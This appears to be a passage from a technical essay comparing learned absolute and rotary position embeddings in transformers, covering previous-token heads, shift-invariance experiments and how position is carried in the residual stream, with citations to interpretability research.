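Even without this selection, accuracy would be weak evidence about the mechanism. The one-circle bound doesn't apply to a head that combines many frequencies, and a large model can divide the work among many heads and layers. It could, for example, number the items in order and then look for the right number. The failures also don't fit the bound closely. At 12 tokens, where one circle can still give a margin of up to 0.14, GPT 5.5 got only 55% right, while GPT 5.4 got 98%. Lack of practice at counting back, or a count that drifts as it gets longer, would also produce low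 scores. Evidence for the mechanism would have to come from inside a model, for instance by checking whether the query for "5" is one step further round each rotary pair than the query for "4".

*The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures on lists of at most 20 items. Qwen3.5-9B named the nth letter from the start of a 20-letter list 83.9% of the time, but the nth from the end only 16.1% of the time. It could still count the items in such lists almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues speculate that counting from the end is hard because it requires subtracting one position from another, and rotary embeddings don't write positions into the residual stream. But a selective-indexing head would not need the subtraction if the number came directly after the list.

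Their other experiments suggest that much of the weakness comes from training. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on position questions with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. Its accuracy on Python expressions that index a list from the end rose from 17% to 71%, with the same attention heads and rotary frequencies as before.

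## Learned and built-in rotations compared

The previous-token heads of GPT-2 small and Gemma 7B do much the same job, but more of the mechanism is built into Gemma's architecture. In GPT-2, training had to produce both the position vectors and the matrices that read them, whereas in Gemma, rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys, and training only had to set the angles between them.

| | Learned absolute embeddings | Rotary embeddings |
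|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the offset alone | approximate, and only if training produces it | exact for a given query and key |
| Same text with higher position numbers | scores and answers change | no change beyond rounding |
| Where position is | in the residual stream, next to content, where heads can copy it | in the angles of queries and keys; attention can still write some into the stream |
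| Cost to a head | two of its dimensions for each circle it reads | fast pairs are of little use for matching content at unknown distances |
| What a head must learn | a rotation of every circle, with the rest of the matrix near zero | a constant angle between query and key in every pair it uses |

### How closely scores follow distance

For a given query and key, a rotary score depends on the offset alone as a matter of algebra. A learned table carries no such guarantee. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, measured how close training had brought several tables to it:

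1. They took the dot product of every pair of position vectors and arranged the results in a square matrix. If the products depend only on the offset, every diagonal of this matrix is constant.
2. They found the constant-diagonal matrix that fits best, which replaces each entry with the average of its diagonal.
3. They calculated R², the share of the variance among the entries that this fitted matrix explains.

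If three positions give the rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 4, 2) and (0, 2, 4), every diagonal is constant and R² is 1. If the last entry were 7 instead, the main diagonal would average 5 and the squared error would be 6 out of a total of 38.2, so R² would fall to 0.84.

Wennberg and Henter plotted R² for the ALBERT models, compact relatives of BERT. The second version of these models trained for longer than the first and had both higher R² and higher average scores on language tasks. In plots of the matrices themselves, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two successors of BERT, have much clearer constant diagonals than BERT. In most BERT models the pattern is clear only for the first 128 positions, because BERT trained mostly on texts of that length, and in some versions the vectors after position 384 look almost untrained. Better models tend to have more regular tables, but the models differ in too many other ways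 to show that regularity made them better.

R² is also a lenient test for a previous-token head. Most of the variance in such a matrix comes from the difference between near and distant positions, but the head depends on small differences between neighbours. On the main circle of GPT-2's table, the dot products for offsets 0 and 1 differ by less than one part in ten thousand. A table could have an R² above 0.99 and still fail to preserve that difference.

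The dot products also leave out the head's own matrices, which can distort the pattern. To include them, Wennberg and Henter replaced every token vector with the vocabulary average and calculated the first-layer scores of ALBERT base v2. For the heads they plotted, the scores from five different attending positions had nearly the same shape, with peaks at short distances.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) measures the variance of the position–position scores along each diagonal, which is zero when the scores depend only on the offset. Across five trained models, most heads had a very small variance, and a single head had a variance of about 8. A head that ignores position also has constant diagonals, so a small variance doesn't show that a head measures distance. One of the plotted heads gives every pair of positions the same score.

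Rotary scores also depend partly on absolute position, because the query and key can themselves change along the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, fitted each head's scores with one free value per offset, then measured how much more variance the query and key positions explained. In Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, the gain averaged 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points across heads. It was 25 to 31 points for the first five attending positions and at most 0.3 after position 200.

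Ruscio and colleagues trace this to the softmax, which at position i divides by a sum over i + 1 tokens, and to position information in the residual stream, which enters the queries and keys. When they removed the causal mask, the gain fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size, and they attribute the lost part to the softmax. This is doubtful, because they describe fitting the scores before the softmax, which the denominator can change only through the outputs of earlier layers. Removing the mask also puts the model in a condition it never trained in. For a previous-token head, the denominator matters little, since it divides all the weights at one position by the same number.

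The second source is partly the first token, which acts as a fixed reference point. Under a causal mask, this token attends only to itself, so its vector is identical in every text that starts with the same marker. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the marker's embedding removed 40% of the effect that remained at the first five positions without the mask.

### The same text at a later position

Approximate dependence on the offset might be good enough in practice. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same text with every position number raised by the same amount, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged.

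In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022), Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, OPT, RoBERTa and BART, which all use absolute embeddings. They kept a start marker at the first position and shifted the rest of the input later by up to several hundred positions. Every model except RoBERTa did drastically worse on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. For GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity when unshifted. On six other tasks, the results of OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters varied erratically with the shift, and the larger models were affected more.

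RoBERTa is also one of the models with clear constant diagonals, which fits the idea that a regular table protects against shifts, though one model is weak evidence. The test is also harsher than ordinary use. In normal training, a sentence never starts at position 300 with almost nothing before it, so some of the damage may come from that mismatch rather than from heads misjudging distance.

Sinha and colleagues left out relative schemes because a shift would not change what such a model computes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on 33 public models in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026). Twelve use absolute embeddings, 16 use rotary embeddings, and five use ALiBi, which subtracts from each attention score an amount proportional to the distance. The first two rows of the table come from eight of these models, and the last row comes from all 28 absolute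 and rotary models.

| Measurement | Absolute | Rotary |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a first-layer score, as a fraction of the largest score | 0.42 to 1.19 | rounding error |
| Share of most likely next tokens that changed | 14% to 87% | at most 0.04% |
| Loss of accuracy when all positions shift by 256 | 0.13 to 0.52 | at most 0.0003 |

The first row records only the worst pair of positions in each model, so it is weak evidence about a typical head. In GPT-2-style tables, the vector for the first position is an outlier, and a shift stops the model from using it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a shift changes the scores of an absolute model for almost every choice of weights. But weights that rotate sinusoidal vectors are among the exceptions, and training can move a model towards exceptions, so the measurements are more informative than the theorem.

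The same contrast appeared in two models trained on a number puzzle. Shifting all positions by 16 partway through a solution reduced the absolute model's success rate from 0.527 to about 0.13 but changed none of the rotary model's outcomes.

However, *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same under moderate shifts for three sentences, including "The capital of France is". These sentences have very predictable continuations, whereas Zhang and colleagues used puzzles, nested brackets and Python code.

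In Yedidia's blurring experiment, averaging the table in groups of ten destroyed the difference between neighbouring positions, but GPT-2 small hardly changed. The averaging moved each vector by fewer than five positions, while a shift of 256 preserves every distance but puts the whole text in the wrong region of the table. The shift results may therefore reflect a dependence on rough location in the text more than damage to previous-token heads.

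Shifting positions leaves a rotary model unaffected only if all positions shift by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues also left the first part of a prompt in place and moved the rest, which lengthened every distance across the gap. This changed accuracy significantly in 63 of the 64 combinations of rotary model and shift size. Even when all positions shifted equally, the accuracy of most rotary models changed by up to 0.022 in a common 16-bit number format, because the angles no longer cancel exactly.

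These results are compatible with those of Ruscio and colleagues. A uniform shift doesn't change a token's distance from the start of the text, so a rotary model can still use that distance to find the token's position.

### Position in the stream and in copied values

In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) measured how much of the residual stream varies with position. They averaged the stream at each position over thousands of texts, subtracted the overall average, and divided the size of the result by the size of the whole centred stream. Averaged over layers, the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text and between 0.07 and 0.21 for the rotary model Llama 2, depending on the text. In both models, the position part occupied only about 9 to 12 dimensions.

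In GPT-2, the dimensions that encode position are almost perpendicular to those that distinguish one text from another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05. Position and content can therefore share the residual stream with little overlap. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector, however, so a larger position component still shrinks the content component, and vice versa. The same probably happens in Farrell's two-layer model.

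Sharing the stream also lets a head copy position. Its value matrix reads the same vector as its key matrix, so a head that attends to a token passes on that token's location unless the value matrix removes the position part. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small do this, and Adler and colleagues describe a clear case in the next layer, L1H2. This head usually attends about one token back, so its output would be nearly constant if it encoded distance. Its output instead encodes absolute position, with 67% of its variation a linear function of the position vector.

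L1H10, which attends widely across the text, writes into many of the same directions. These heads and three others that attend mainly to the beginning-of-text token create the second position code that later layers read. A 20-dimensional subspace holds 88% of the variance in the heads' combined positional output. The original table needs about ten dimensions, so the two codes together take up roughly 4% of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

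When Adler and colleagues repeated their survey on Gemma-2-2B, they found no such group of early heads. The 20 heads that departed most from their average behaviour on individual tokens were all in layers 7 to 17. Adler and colleagues attribute the difference to rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys but not values. This explanation is convincing for the first layer, where a rotary model's values contain no positional information. Comparing two models that differ in size, data and design can't establish it for later layers, and Song and Zhong's figures for Llama 2 show that a rotary model's residual stream can carry some positional information.

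*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, though for images. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token with a row and a column. In four models with absolute embeddings, about 20 of several thousand features held most of the position information, and each of these responded to a band of rows or columns. Setting these features to zero in an early layer removed the spatial structure, and no later layer restored it.

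Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six of twelve layers in four rotary models. By the last layer, the models had rebuilt 50% to 71% of the spatial structure. A rotary model receives position again in every layer, while an absolute model receives it only once and can't recover it after it is removed from the stream. The rotary models used the edge of the image as a landmark, much as language models can use the start of a text. A linear probe on the stream a third of the way through the model read the row and column of border patches with 95% to 100% accuracy, but those of interior patches with only 14% to 56%.

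Absolute embeddings use more of a head's dimensions than rotary embeddings do, because the head needs two dimensions for every circle it reads. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the construction by Kong and colleagues would take up half of a 64-dimensional head. A rotary previous-token head can produce its constant query and key from a single direction of the stream that is the same for every token. The fixed-offset heads that Cheng and colleagues examined come close to doing this.

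Rotary embeddings put heads that match content at a disadvantage. The rotation applies to every pair of dimensions in every head, so a head that doesn't use distance has to rely mainly on the pairs that rotate slowly. With absolute embeddings, such a head can ignore the directions that carry position.

### What a head has to learn

Both designs can produce the same score, a sum of cosines that peaks at offset k, but they differ in how much of the matrix training has to control. With 16 circles, the part of the query–key map that acts on positions is a 32-by-32 block with 1,024 entries. For the score to depend only on the offset, each circle can have just two free numbers, a scale and an angle, for a total of 32. In the learned design, training has to hold the remaining 992 degrees of freedom, which are the reflection parts and the links between different frequencies, close to zero. Musat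 and colleagues proved that training can keep them at zero without help from the architecture, but their proof assumes conditions that ordinary text doesn't fully meet.

In a rotary head with 16 pairs and constant queries and keys, the same 32 numbers determine the score. The head has no counterpart to the other 992 because the architecture never mixes or reflects pairs. A model with learned absolute positions also has to learn the circles, and GPT-2 small's position table alone has 786,432 entries.

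With both learned and built-in rotations, a head must learn the angles and learn to ignore content. When the distance isn't measured in tokens, as with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the head must learn the entire rotation under either scheme.

If learned tables approximate a function of the offset, a model can learn that function directly. Wennberg and Henter added to each attention score a sum of five bell-shaped functions of the offset, or bumps, and learned their heights, widths and centres separately for every head. The bumps took 2,160 parameters, compared with 65,536 in ALBERT's position table. Adding them to the existing embeddings raised ALBERT's median score on seven of eight language tasks, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Results were weaker when the bumps replaced the embeddings, possibly because the model had originally trained with a table. Unlike a circle, a bump never aliases,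 but its centre is fixed for each head, so it can't provide the token-dependent distances that selective indexing needs.

### What the position scheme leaves open

Neither scheme requires a head to give its target token the highest score. According to Song and Zhong, in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position part of the score is highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. Such a head can find the previous token only if something else lowers the current token's score, as Yedidia proposed for the early previous-token heads.

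Rotary heads can do the same. If the key starts a quarter turn behind the query instead of one token's angle ahead, the pair contributes −sin(ωd) at offset d, which slopes downward from the current token as d increases. This is the tangent mechanism with a constant angle instead of a learned matrix. The small rotary heads that Singh and colleagues trained to copy the previous token likewise relied on a content term to lower the current token's score.

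The position-encoding scheme also doesn't determine how many heads contribute to finding a fixed distance. Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, and so does the two-layer model with learned absolute embeddings that Farrell studied. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the sharpest previous-token head, L4H11, is in the fifth layer and appears to combine the output of six earlier heads. Heads in all three models read from the same kind of residual stream, so a rotary model could also learn a head like L4H11.
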